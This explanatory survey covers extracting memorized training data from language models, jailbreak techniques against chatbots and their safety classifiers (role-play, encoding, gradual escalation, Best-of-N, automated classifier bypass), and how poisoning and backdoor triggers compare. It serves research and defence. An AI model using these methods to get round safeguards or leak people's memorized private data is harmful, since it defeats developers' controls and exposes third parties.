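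In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024 with 70 billion weights. They found that it had memorized only about 0.6% of the passages they sampled from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, but essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*.

Memorizing a text reduces the loss on it, so training can reward memorization. A model can predict much ordinary prose from general patterns of language, but it can reliably predict a stranger's telephone number only by storing it. If the number appears on hundreds of pages, training on each one pushes the weights towards storing it. Even so, Cooper and colleagues say that nobody fully understands why models memorize some texts and not others.

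### Measuring extraction

In the standard test, called discoverable extraction, a researcher splits a passage from the training data into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The model continues the prefix, always choosing the most probable next token (greedy decoding). If the first 50 tokens it generates match the suffix exactly, the passage counts as extracted.

This test requires a copy of the training text. An attacker who doesn't have one must find prompts that produce memorized text, then recognize that text among the model's other output. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of attack in *Retracing the Past*. They counted an output as verbatim extraction if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched a document in the training data.

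Both tests give a yes-or-no answer for each output, but most chatbots choose their words partly at random. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore calculated how likely a model was to produce a given suffix:

p = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token 50)

where each probability depends on the prefix and the earlier tokens of the suffix. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 99%, it produces the whole suffix with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. At 90% per token, the figure is only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A long exact match is therefore unlikely unless the model is extremely confident about almost every token.

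The chance of seeing the suffix at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for repeated jailbreak attempts. To have a 90% chance of extraction, an attacker would need 3 samples in the first case and 446 in the second. Taking 446 samples might be worthwhile for a credit card number, because the attacker can check whether each number works.

A researcher can calculate p without generating all these samples, by running the passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Hayes and colleagues also generated 1,000 samples for each of 250 passages, and the results matched the calculation.

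Greedy decoding can miss a memorized passage because of a single token. In one example from a 12-billion-weight Pythia model, the correct token was the model's first choice for the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but its second choice for the next one. Greedy decoding therefore chose the wrong token and never returned to the original text. With random sampling, the model produced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average.

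Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from Pythia's training data, all taken from the Enron e-mails, a public collection from a bankrupt energy company.

| Pythia model | Extracted by greedy decoding | Extracted at least once, given enough samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion weights | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| 12 billion weights | 3.07% | 16.07% |

With few samples, random sampling can extract less memorized text than greedy decoding. An attacker who wanted to be 99.9% sure of extracting each passage would need more than 169 samples per passage from the smaller model to match the greedy rate. An ordinary user who asks once or twice may therefore see less memorized text than a developer's greedy test suggests.

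### What increases memorization

The best-known early attack was on GPT-2, in the 2021 paper *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* by Carlini and colleagues. They generated a wide range of texts with the model, used a form of membership inference to rank them by how likely they were to be memorized, and checked those at the top. Perplexity alone was a poor guide to memorization because GPT-2 tended to repeat short phrases, and repetitive text is easy to predict. They therefore compared each text's perplexity with its compressed size, which is also small for repetitive text. The attack recovered hundreds of exact passages from the training data, some of them rare or sensitive.

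*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, a 2022 paper by another team that included Carlini, examined what makes extraction easier. Larger models reproduced more of their training data. Models also reproduced a passage more often when it appeared more times in the training data or when the prompt contained more of the text that preceded it.

Later experiments showed the same trends. Greedy extraction from the Enron e-mails rose from 0.76% with a 1-billion-weight Pythia model to 3.07% with the 12-billion-weight one. Hayes and colleagues had more success extracting telephone numbers from Pythia when the numbers appeared many times in the training data. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

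### Whole books from open-weight models

Copyright lawsuits concern particular works, so an average over a training set is of little use to a court. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books individually on 14 open-weight models. They moved through each book 10 characters at a time, testing a 50-token prefix and suffix at each position, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if the model, when given the prefix, had at least a 0.1% chance of producing the exact suffix.

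The table compares the first Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. It gives the share of each book's text that was inside a suffix the model produced with at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
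| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models trained on Books3, so a model can train on a book and memorize almost none of it. Most of the 200 books had results similar to those for *Sandman Slim*. The heavily memorized books were often popular ones, which probably have more copies and quotations on the web. But popularity doesn't explain the differences between models. At the team's usual 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, which are about the same size. Newer Llama models also tended to memorize more than older ones of similar size.

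The team chose only half of the books at random, and included some of the others because they expected more memorization. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how many of the books in Books3 a model has memorized.

These tests recover a book only in fragments and require much of its text as prefixes. The team therefore tried to generate the entire first Harry Potter book from its opening few words. They used beam search, which develops several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable one at the end. Llama 3.1 70B generated 50 tokens at a time, working only from its own recent output after the opening. When it stopped at the end of a chapter, the program added the next chapter heading.

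The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. After minor clean-up, the copy scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. The team describes this as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the other books they tested.

Cooper and colleagues think these results help both sides in copyright cases. A model that contains most of a novel could count as a copy of it, which would be a serious problem for a company that lets anyone download the weights. But memorization varies so much from book to book that thousands of authors would have difficulty suing as a class.

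### Extraction without knowing the text

The book experiments began with text the researchers already had, but Ko and colleagues attacked models without any knowledge of their training data. They started from an earlier trick, telling a model to repeat one word forever, which sometimes makes it recite training data instead. But this rarely works. Llama 2 70B stopped repeating the word on 78% of 500 such prompts, but only one prompt produced an exact 50-token match.

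The team noticed that the model became very uncertain about its next token just before it began to recite. They measured this uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ p(token) × log p(token), over the whole vocabulary

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token, and highest when every token is equally likely. The confusion-inducing attack uses the model's weights to search for a short string of tokens that keeps the average entropy high. The model then continues the string, and the researchers search public pretraining datasets for matches. The table shows the share of 500 prompts that produced an exact match of at least 50 tokens.

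| Prompt | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a word | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Five tokens from Wikipedia | 7.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Random tokens | 7.4% | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| Confusion-inducing string | 16.0% | 22.2% | 6.0% |

The 22.2% is a share of prompts, so it doesn't mean the attack recovered 22.2% of the training data. Several prompts could also have produced the same famous passage. Random tokens, which take no effort to find, were about half as effective on Llama 2.

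Some of the matches may be predictable text that the model hadn't memorized. The team removed highly repetitive matches, but a 50-token passage with only five different tokens could pass their filter. They found that the attack's outputs were more varied than those from the repeated-word prompts. They also suggest that this kind of leak requires confusion, though extraction in general doesn't, because a model will also recite a memorized passage when someone types its opening words.

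### Fine-tuned and diffusion models

The attack was much less effective on open-weight chat models. On Llama 2-Chat 70B, only 1.2% of the confusion-inducing strings produced an exact match. Ko and colleagues then fine-tuned the chat models on questions paired with answers to different questions, which pushed them back towards simply continuing text. The rate for Llama 2-Chat rose to 3.0%. Random tokens reached 2.4% after the same fine-tuning, so most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning.

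For Llama 3-Instruct 70B, Ko and colleagues highlight a rate of 18.8%, but this allows up to 10 of the 50 tokens to be wrong. The rate for exact matches was 6.0%. Even so, the experiment shows that post-training can hide memorized text without removing it from the weights.

A fine-tuned model can also memorize its fine-tuning data, which may be much more private than a web page. Savine fine-tuned Llama 2 on medical reports about the side effects of drugs, then gave it the first half of each report and compared its continuation with the second half. He used LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to some of the model's matrices:

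new matrix = W + B × A

Here W is the original matrix, and B and A are much smaller ones. Their inner dimension, called the rank, sets how much the addition can store. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. A higher rank led to more memorization, though the effect levelled off. Adapting the matrices that determine what information the model takes from earlier tokens contributed more to memorization than adapting those that determine which tokens it attends to.

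Almost all of this research concerns models that write from left to right. Diffusion language models start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* that using more steps generally makes exact extraction more likely. Suppose a model has memorized that a blank name is either Anna Smith or Boris Jones, with equal probability. If it fills in both words at once, it picks each independently and writes "Anna Smith" a quarter of the time. If it fills in the first name before the surname, it can use the first name to choose the surname, and writes "Anna Smith" half the time.

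Their proof assumes that correct context never makes the remaining words harder to recover, and they also checked this assumption by experiment. When they gave both kinds of model the text before a piece of personal information, the diffusion models leaked much less of it. But a diffusion model can also use the text after a gap, so an attacker who knew the text on both sides might extract more than this comparison suggests.

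### What counts as memorization

Some of the disagreement about how much models memorize comes from tests that would also count text a model has never seen as memorized. The simplest such test puts a passage in the prompt and asks the model to repeat it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tried this on the chat version of OLMo 2 32B with 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that weren't in it. The model repeated both sets equally well, so the test measured its ability to copy from the prompt.

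A prompt can also supply the answer less obviously. One published method searches for a prompt that makes the model output a given passage and is shorter than that passage, and treats success as evidence of memorization. It works on Llama 2 13B with a famous saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The team found that it also works with something a basketball player said in 2026, which the model could not have memorized because it was released years earlier. Similarly, a model that sees a person's name and employer in the prompt may be able to guess their e-mail address without having memorized it.

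A model can also complete predictable text without having seen the exact sequence. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples such as the alphabet, a run of dates and a list of American presidents with their terms of office. Boilerplate is also common among the texts that pass extraction tests. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), many of the training documents that a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model could continue exactly for 25 tokens were software licences. A model may well have memorized a licence, but reciting one does little harm.

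Some researchers conclude that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues argue instead that it needs a proper comparison. Their test scores a suspected passage by how likely the model is to produce it, then scores similar passages that weren't in the training data (controls) in the same way:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) ÷ (number of controls + 1)

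If 4 of 999 controls score at least as high as the suspected passage, the p-value is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5%. A low value means the passage is more predictable than we would expect if the model had never seen it. With the repeat-after-me prompt, the controls score as high as the training passages, so the test gives no evidence of memorization.

Comparing with passages outside the training data matters most when the passages are short. With 10-token suffixes from Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but it also reproduced passages it wasn't trained on about 24% as often. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives. The true share could be higher if the comparison passages come from newer Wikipedia articles, as the paper suggests they can, because newer articles are harder to predict. The same problem made early membership tests look too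 successful.

Requiring an exact match causes errors in the other direction, because a copy with one comma changed doesn't count. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, counted 50-token suffixes that needed no more than five tokens inserted, deleted or replaced. There are far too many such variants to check one by one, so they used a form of beam search to find the most likely ones and added up their probabilities. This gives a minimum, since the search may miss some. The results for OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia were:

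| Method | Exact copies only | Up to five changes |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Total probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

On articles written after the model's training data ended, the rates were close to zero. The effect was larger for Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, where allowing small changes added 1,606 passages to those the team could extract. With the team's settings, the model could not have produced the exact text of about 80% of the added passages. For one of these, the model's version differed from the original only by a space after a dash, and the model produced a near copy at least 77.7% of the time. A reader would not notice that difference, so a near copy like this of a private letter would be as much of a leak as an exact one.

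A model can also memorize a passage without being likely to output it. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with similar books that weren't, a probability as low as 10^−27 to 10^−21 for a 50-token suffix was enough to indicate memorization. An attacker would need at least around 10^21 samples to see such a passage once. The team therefore calls a passage extractable only if this comparison indicates memorization and the model is almost certain to produce the passage within a realistic number of attempts. A memorized passage that isn't extractable may still matter in a copyright case about what the weights contain, but an attacker couldn't recover it just by sampling from the model.

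## How jailbreaks work, and how they differ from attacks on training data

Most of the extraction attacks above targeted models without safeguards. To get forbidden answers from a production model, an attacker needs a jailbreak.

### Why prompts defeat refusal training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard explanation of why jailbreaks work. It studies attackers who can chat with a model but can't see its weights or change the developer's instructions, and proposes two reasons why they succeed.

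One reason jailbreaks work is that a model's training aims can conflict. A chatbot is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two against the third. In one test, researchers gave GPT-4 harmful requests and told it to begin each answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The phrase is harmless, so instruction training makes the model likely to comply. Once it has written the phrase, pretraining makes it likely to carry on with the answer, because a refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic yes in ordinary text. When the researchers asked for a plain greeting instead, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers.

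The second reason is that refusals generalize less widely than abilities. Pretraining covers trillions of tokens in many languages and formats, while refusal training covers far less. A model can therefore learn to read a format in which nobody has taught it to refuse. Wei and colleagues wrote harmful requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, and GPT-4 understood and answered them. The researchers inferred that its safety training had contained no requests like these, though they couldn't see the data.

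Attacks built on these two ideas worked on over 96% of the test requests, including all 32 from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-team exercises. The team counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate. The main targets, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, are now long out of date.

Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models wouldn't solve the problem, because more training doesn't stop the aims from competing and a more capable model understands more formats that its safety training may have missed. Later evidence fits their argument. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models' scores on a hard science exam with their resistance to attack, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into defences.

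### The main families

Role framing puts the request inside a story or gives the model a character with no rules. Kumari's *Explained*, a November 2026 guide in Business Standard, describes the aim as getting the model to treat a forbidden request as part of the role-play. Other attackers disguise the request with codes, odd spellings or translation, which works when the model can read the disguised request but hasn't learned to refuse it in that form.

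Some attacks, such as Crescendo, which Microsoft described in 2024, take several messages. The attacker starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden subject in small steps. Microsoft said this could get past safety filters in fewer than 10 exchanges. Many-example prompts instead fill a single long message with made-up exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and the model tends to continue the pattern.

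Optimized strings come from a program that searches for text that makes the model more likely to comply. If the attacker has the model's weights, the program can calculate which changes to the string will help. Otherwise it has to rely on the model's replies, or on token probabilities if the API provides them. The resulting strings often look like gibberish.

Attackers can also combine these methods. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the idea that techniques a model resists separately may succeed when combined, because the combination is further from anything in the model's safety training.

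Even the older families of jailbreak still work on widely used chatbots. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*, the US Government Accountability Office tested the consumer versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok that were available in spring 2026. Investigators asked for help planning attacks, and every chatbot refused at first. They then used role-play, encoded requests, false claims of a legitimate purpose and gradual escalation. Each chatbot produced a plan in under 12 hours.

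### Best-of-N and the number of attempts

Random variation takes the least skill. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) had a program randomly change the spelling and capitalization of a harmful request, send it, and try again with different changes until the model complied or N attempts had failed. They tested 159 requests and checked apparent successes by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain English, 41% within 100 varied attempts and 78% within 10,000.

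Across the models they tested, success roughly followed a power law:

−ln(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here ASR is the share of requests answered within N attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. A curve through the last two Claude figures has a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, so 1,000 attempts should give:

ASR = e^(−3.2 × 1,000^(−0.28)) ≈ 63%

Each tenfold increase in attempts nearly halves −ln(ASR), where ASR is the attack success rate. The team fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts on each model and used it to predict the success rate at 10,000. For text, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average.

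When the team sent the successful prompts again, they produced harmful answers only about 30% of the time. Still, 500 varied attempts succeeded on at least 3.5 times as many requests as 500 copies of the plain request. Adding a many-example prompt cut the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274, although the many-example prompt alone had worked on only 6.3% of requests.

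Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. If every request had the same chance of success per attempt, the failure rate would fall exponentially. In practice the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain, which slows the fall. Biroli's model gives each request a difficulty, E, and assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve:

average chance of success per attempt = e^(−E)

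ASR within N attempts = average over all requests of 1 − (1 − e^(−E))^N

The resulting curve looks like a power law over a limited range, but its exponent slowly rises with N. A forecast with a fixed exponent would therefore be too low for a very persistent attacker. That may explain why Hughes and colleagues consistently underestimated the final rate for the models that were easiest to break. Biroli's formula predicted results at 10,000 attempts from data on at most 100, but the tests used open models of only 3 to 9 billion weights. Most of the tests also added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which a user of a commercial chatbot can't do.

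Both formulas assume that the attempts differ. Sending the same prompt 1,000 times to a model that always gives the same reply amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends that researchers report the number of distinct responses divided by N, a ratio that should be close to 1.

### How hard a jailbreak was in 2025 and 2026

The UK AI Security Institute measures a model's defences by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. By December 2025 they had found one for every system they had tested, though the time they needed had risen sharply for some. In tests of two leading systems released six months apart, an expert used a publicly known method to get answers about biological misuse from the first in 10 minutes, but needed a new method and more than 7 hours for the second.

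Progress against jailbreaks was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of a talk by a member of the institute's red team, reports that finding a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break. Developers of the better-defended systems had done more safety training, fixed known jailbreaks faster, and added classifiers, separate models that check messages for harmful material.

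In over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming, only one attack fully succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that beat them using only feedback on whether the classifier had blocked each message. The institute scored answers to difficult questions about biological misuse by how many specific technical details they contained.

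| Target | Average score | Messages sent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 25.5%, or 68% with better prompting | 660,000 | $330 |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | 75.6% | 800,000 | $210 |

The attack was harder than its cost suggests. It took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. The institute also used accounts that were exempt from bans, while an ordinary account that set off a filter so often would probably lose access. The institute therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many messages, since improving a classifier that judges one exchange at a time may only slow the attack down. Getting past the underlying model's refusals was much easier and took only a basic jailbreak written by a person.

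Defences that do well against old attacks can fail against adaptive ones, which attackers design to beat a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

Developers' models still differed widely in how well they resisted jailbreaks in July 2026, when FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). A program combined known techniques into several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and similar attacks. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a prompt that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that worked in every domain cost $58, and one for cyber attacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300.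 FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

This is compatible with the institute's record of breaking everything it tests, because FAR.AI's headline figures assume a low-effort attacker who reuses known techniques, while the institute's experts invent new ones. The two also tested different models.

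Figures from the security company Gray Swan also differ between models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported in December 2026 that attacks using instructions meant to change a model's behaviour succeeded 2.3% of the time on Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These percentages can't be compared with the institute's hours or FAR.AI's dollars, and none of the three measures how much harm a successful jailbreak could do.

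A draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is meant to grade jailbreaks used for cyber attacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it rates a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four points: how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Capability gain matters most, so a jailbreak that only helps with what an attacker could already do by other means scores low.

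### The three attacks compared

The table gives the typical case for each attack.

| | Jailbreak | Poisoning | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After training, during use | Before or during training | After training, during use |
| Access needed | Sending prompts | Getting text or labels into the training data | Sending prompts; weights or token probabilities help |
| What it violates | Use policy | Integrity of the model | Confidentiality of the training data |
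| Who is harmed | Usually third parties | Users, and people affected by what the model does | People and companies whose text the model memorized |
| Does the effect persist? | Not beyond the conversation, but the prompt is reusable | Yes, in every copy of the weights | The model doesn't change, but nobody can take back a leak |
| Traces left | Prompts and answers in the provider's logs | Documents in the dataset, and the behaviour itself | Prompts and answers in the provider's logs |
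| Does a filter update repair it? | Often, for a known prompt | Only if the developer knows the trigger or the planted behaviour | It can block known passages |
| Does retraining repair it? | Partly, because new prompts may still work | Yes, if the developer removes the poison first | Yes, if the developer removes the text first |

Poisoning has to happen before training ends because it works through updates to the weights. The poisoner may wait months to find out whether the documents got into the training data, while a jailbreaker can revise a prompt after every reply. Someone who plants a backdoor also has to get the trigger into the finished model's input, unless the trigger occurs naturally in users' work.

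The same difference affects how much access an attacker needs. A prompt is enough for a jailbreak because the abilities the attacker wants are already in the model. A prompt can also be enough for extraction if the model has memorized the text. Access to the model's weights or output probabilities can save the attacker thousands of samples.

A jailbreak violates use policy because it gives users something the developer meant to withhold. The user is the attacker, so the victims are usually outside the conversation, such as the targets of a fraud. Poisoning violates the model's integrity because the model no longer behaves as its developer intended, which may harm honest users. Training-data extraction harms people who may never have used the model.

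Of the three attacks, only poisoning changes the model's weights, so only poisoning has a lasting effect on the model, though later training may weaken it. Extraction doesn't change the model, but the attacker keeps the extracted training text.

Provider logs record jailbreaks and extraction attempts, but not those run against an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer. Even in the logs, an extraction prompt may be an innocent-looking line from a book. Poisoned documents stay in the dataset if the developer keeps it, but they are hard to find without knowing the trigger, and the *Winter Soldier* experiments showed that the trigger doesn't have to appear in them.

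Filters can stop a known jailbreak, trigger or passage without changing the weights, but they are less reliable against variations, including near copies of memorized text. Training on more refusals can cover more kinds of request, but it will always miss some prompts. Retraining without the poison or the private text removes the cause, but the developer has to find the documents and then pay for the training. None of this repairs open weights that people have already downloaded, as the UK AI Security Institute points out for jailbreaks.

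### Cases on the boundary

A backdoor trigger can look exactly like an optimized jailbreak string. Both may be gibberish that stops the model from refusing, as in the attack by Rando and Tramèr. But an optimized string exploits a weakness that training left by accident, while a trigger works because someone put examples into the training data to give it that effect.

A developer who finds such a string in a log can't tell from its appearance whether it is an optimized jailbreak or a backdoor trigger. One test would be to retrain the model without the suspicious data and try the string again. An easier test would be to try the string on unrelated models, because optimized strings sometimes work on other models, while an arbitrary trigger shouldn't work on a model that never trained on the poisoned data. This second test wouldn't be conclusive, since many optimized strings don't transfer and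 two developers may have used the same poisoned dataset. The developer needs to know which kind of string it is because blocking one trigger would leave the backdoor in the weights, and other triggers might still activate it.

Prompt injection can deliver the trigger for harmful behaviour that poisoning created. In the rare-string attack by Hu and colleagues, the agent reads the trigger in a web page or support ticket, so the agent's user can be honest and the attacker needs no account with the provider. A filter that looks for hidden instructions could miss the string because the string contains no instructions.

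Extraction doesn't need a jailbreak if nothing stops the model from reciting its training data. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, reproduced the first Harry Potter book from its opening words without refusing. A production model might refuse the same request, so the attacker might need a jailbreak first. The jailbreak would then violate the use policy and the extraction would violate confidentiality, even if a single prompt did both.

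The methods overlap too. Ko and colleagues searched for strings that confused a model into outputting its training data, much as other attackers search for strings that stop a model from refusing requests. Someone who saw only the string couldn't tell which attack it was for. The model's answer would make this clearer, though recognizing memorized text can require searching the training data.

### Are all three failures to control inputs?

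Poisoned documents, jailbreaks and extraction prompts are all text that someone outside the company may have written and that the developer lets reach the model. A language model cannot reliably separate text it should learn from or obey from text it should ignore. Some precautions help against more than one of these attacks, such as recording where text came from, limiting how much one source can contribute, and looking for patterns across many documents or messages.

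Separate teams for training data and prompts could miss attacks that involve both. The team that checks training data may never see the trigger in a web page, and the team that filters prompts may not know that the trigger does anything. Wang and Luan warn against studying attacks in isolation because one can strengthen or weaken another. In one study they cite, planting a backdoor made it harder for someone else to copy the model by querying it.

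Extraction is the hardest of the three attacks to explain as a failure of input control. The private e-mail in the training data wasn't an attack, and a prompt containing its first line doesn't look like one. The developer could have screened both perfectly for malicious content, and the model could still have leaked the e-mail. The failure was that the model memorized something private and could output it. If including the e-mail counts as a failure of input control, then so does almost any fault in a trained model.

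Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to the way developers train models. An attacker can word a request for dangerous information as an ordinary question, so a filter may have to understand the request as well as the model does. Otherwise, the attacker can use a language that the model can read and the filter can't. Checking the model's answer may then be easier than checking the prompt.

Input controls work best against poisoning and prompt injection, where a developer can often restrict who supplies the text. They work less well against jailbreaks, because a public chatbot has to accept prompts from strangers, and worst against extraction. A company that relied only on input controls could block every known jailbreak and still have a model that outputs a customer's address when anyone types the customer's name.

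## Attacks that combine poisoning, extraction and jailbreaks

A chatbot may have memorized a private e-mail but never output it, because post-training taught it to answer questions rather than continue whatever text it sees. A jailbreak can overcome that training and make the chatbot output the e-mail. Someone who can plant text in the training data, or tamper with a model before others use it, can also make the model memorize more of other people's data.

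### Making ChatGPT recite its training data

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. They first gave it a few random tokens to continue, a method that works on open-weight models. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens they collected were part of a long exact match with known web text, so ChatGPT seemed to have memorized almost nothing. The rate was higher for every open-weight model they tested, and at least 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model without the chat training.

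The team then told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It usually repeated the word several hundred times before writing something unrelated. Most of this text was nonsense, but some of it was word-for-word training data. With this prompt, ChatGPT produced memorized text about 150 times as often as before.

The trick worked only with words that are a single token. In tests, the chance that the Instruct model would repeat such a word again fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repetitions. With words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% after several thousand. The team can't fully explain this, but they suspect that a long run of one token affects the model much like the marker between documents in pretraining, after which the model learns to ignore the earlier text and start something new. They found some support for this in the internals of a small Llama model, but the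 evidence is indirect because that model didn't recite any training data when it stopped repeating the word.

### Checking and counting the matches

OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the team combined four public pretraining datasets into a 9-terabyte collection. They counted an output as memorized if at least 50 consecutive tokens of it appeared verbatim in the collection. To choose that length, they looked at news articles written after the datasets were complete. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap with the collection was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled this to be safe.

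An attack that cost $200 recovered more than 10,000 different passages of training data, the longest over 4,000 characters. These included whole poems, computer code and a bitcoin address. Of 15,000 outputs checked, 16.9% contained memorized personal information, such as a real person's telephone number or e-mail address.

The true number was probably higher, because the collection held only part of the web. The team searched Google by hand for text from 494 outputs and found 150 of them online, while the automatic check had found only 70.

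They also estimated how much more they could have extracted with a larger budget. The Good–Turing method, which ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen, starts from a simple ratio:

chance that the next memorized passage is new ≈ passages seen exactly once ÷ all passages seen, counting repeats

If an attacker has collected 100 passages and 80 of them have appeared only once, the next has about an 80% chance of being new. More than 93% of the different passages from ChatGPT had appeared only once, so the attack still had many more to extract. The method estimated that at least 1.5 million different 50-token sequences could be extracted. The team thought the real total might be closer to a gigabyte of text, but that estimate assumes ChatGPT would behave like GPT-Neo, a much smaller open model, over a far longer attack.

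An attacker without such a collection would have to work out which outputs were real. The team says membership inference can do this with high precision, but reports a precision of only a little above 30% when checked by web search. That might be good enough for telephone numbers, which an attacker can try one by one, but it would leave many false leads.

### What the patch left behind

A second test on the same text produced the most useful result for developers. The team took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had already output every one. The Instruct model completed 75%.

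The two models probably went through different post-training, so they must have memorized these passages in pretraining. ChatGPT's chat training hid the passages from the standard test without removing them. A developer who tested only the finished chatbot would have concluded that it leaked very little.

On 30 August 2023 the team told OpenAI about the attack, and they published it 90 days later. In the paper, they thank the company for working with them to mitigate the problem, but they don't describe what OpenAI changed. In their blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, they point out that a developer could easily block requests to repeat a word many times. This would stop one exploit but leave the vulnerability, since the model would still contain the text and another prompt might still make it break off. The word trick didn't work on any other production model they tried.

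### Fine-tuning as a way round chat training

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, described two attacks that undo a model's chat training and recovered thousands of training examples. One attack used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Cooper, who worked on both versions, explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that the fine-tuning weakened ChatGPT's post-training, so the model again produced text from its earlier training. The recovered text included passages from *New York Times* articles. The team again required matches of at least 50 tokens, and didn't count anything they had uploaded for fine-tuning.

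The customer changes only a private copy of the model, so this attack doesn't make the public chatbot leak training data. But it lets an outsider search for memorized training data in a model whose weights the developer has never released. Experiments by Ko and colleagues on open-weight chat models suggest that the same approach works on other models, though with modest rates of exact extraction.

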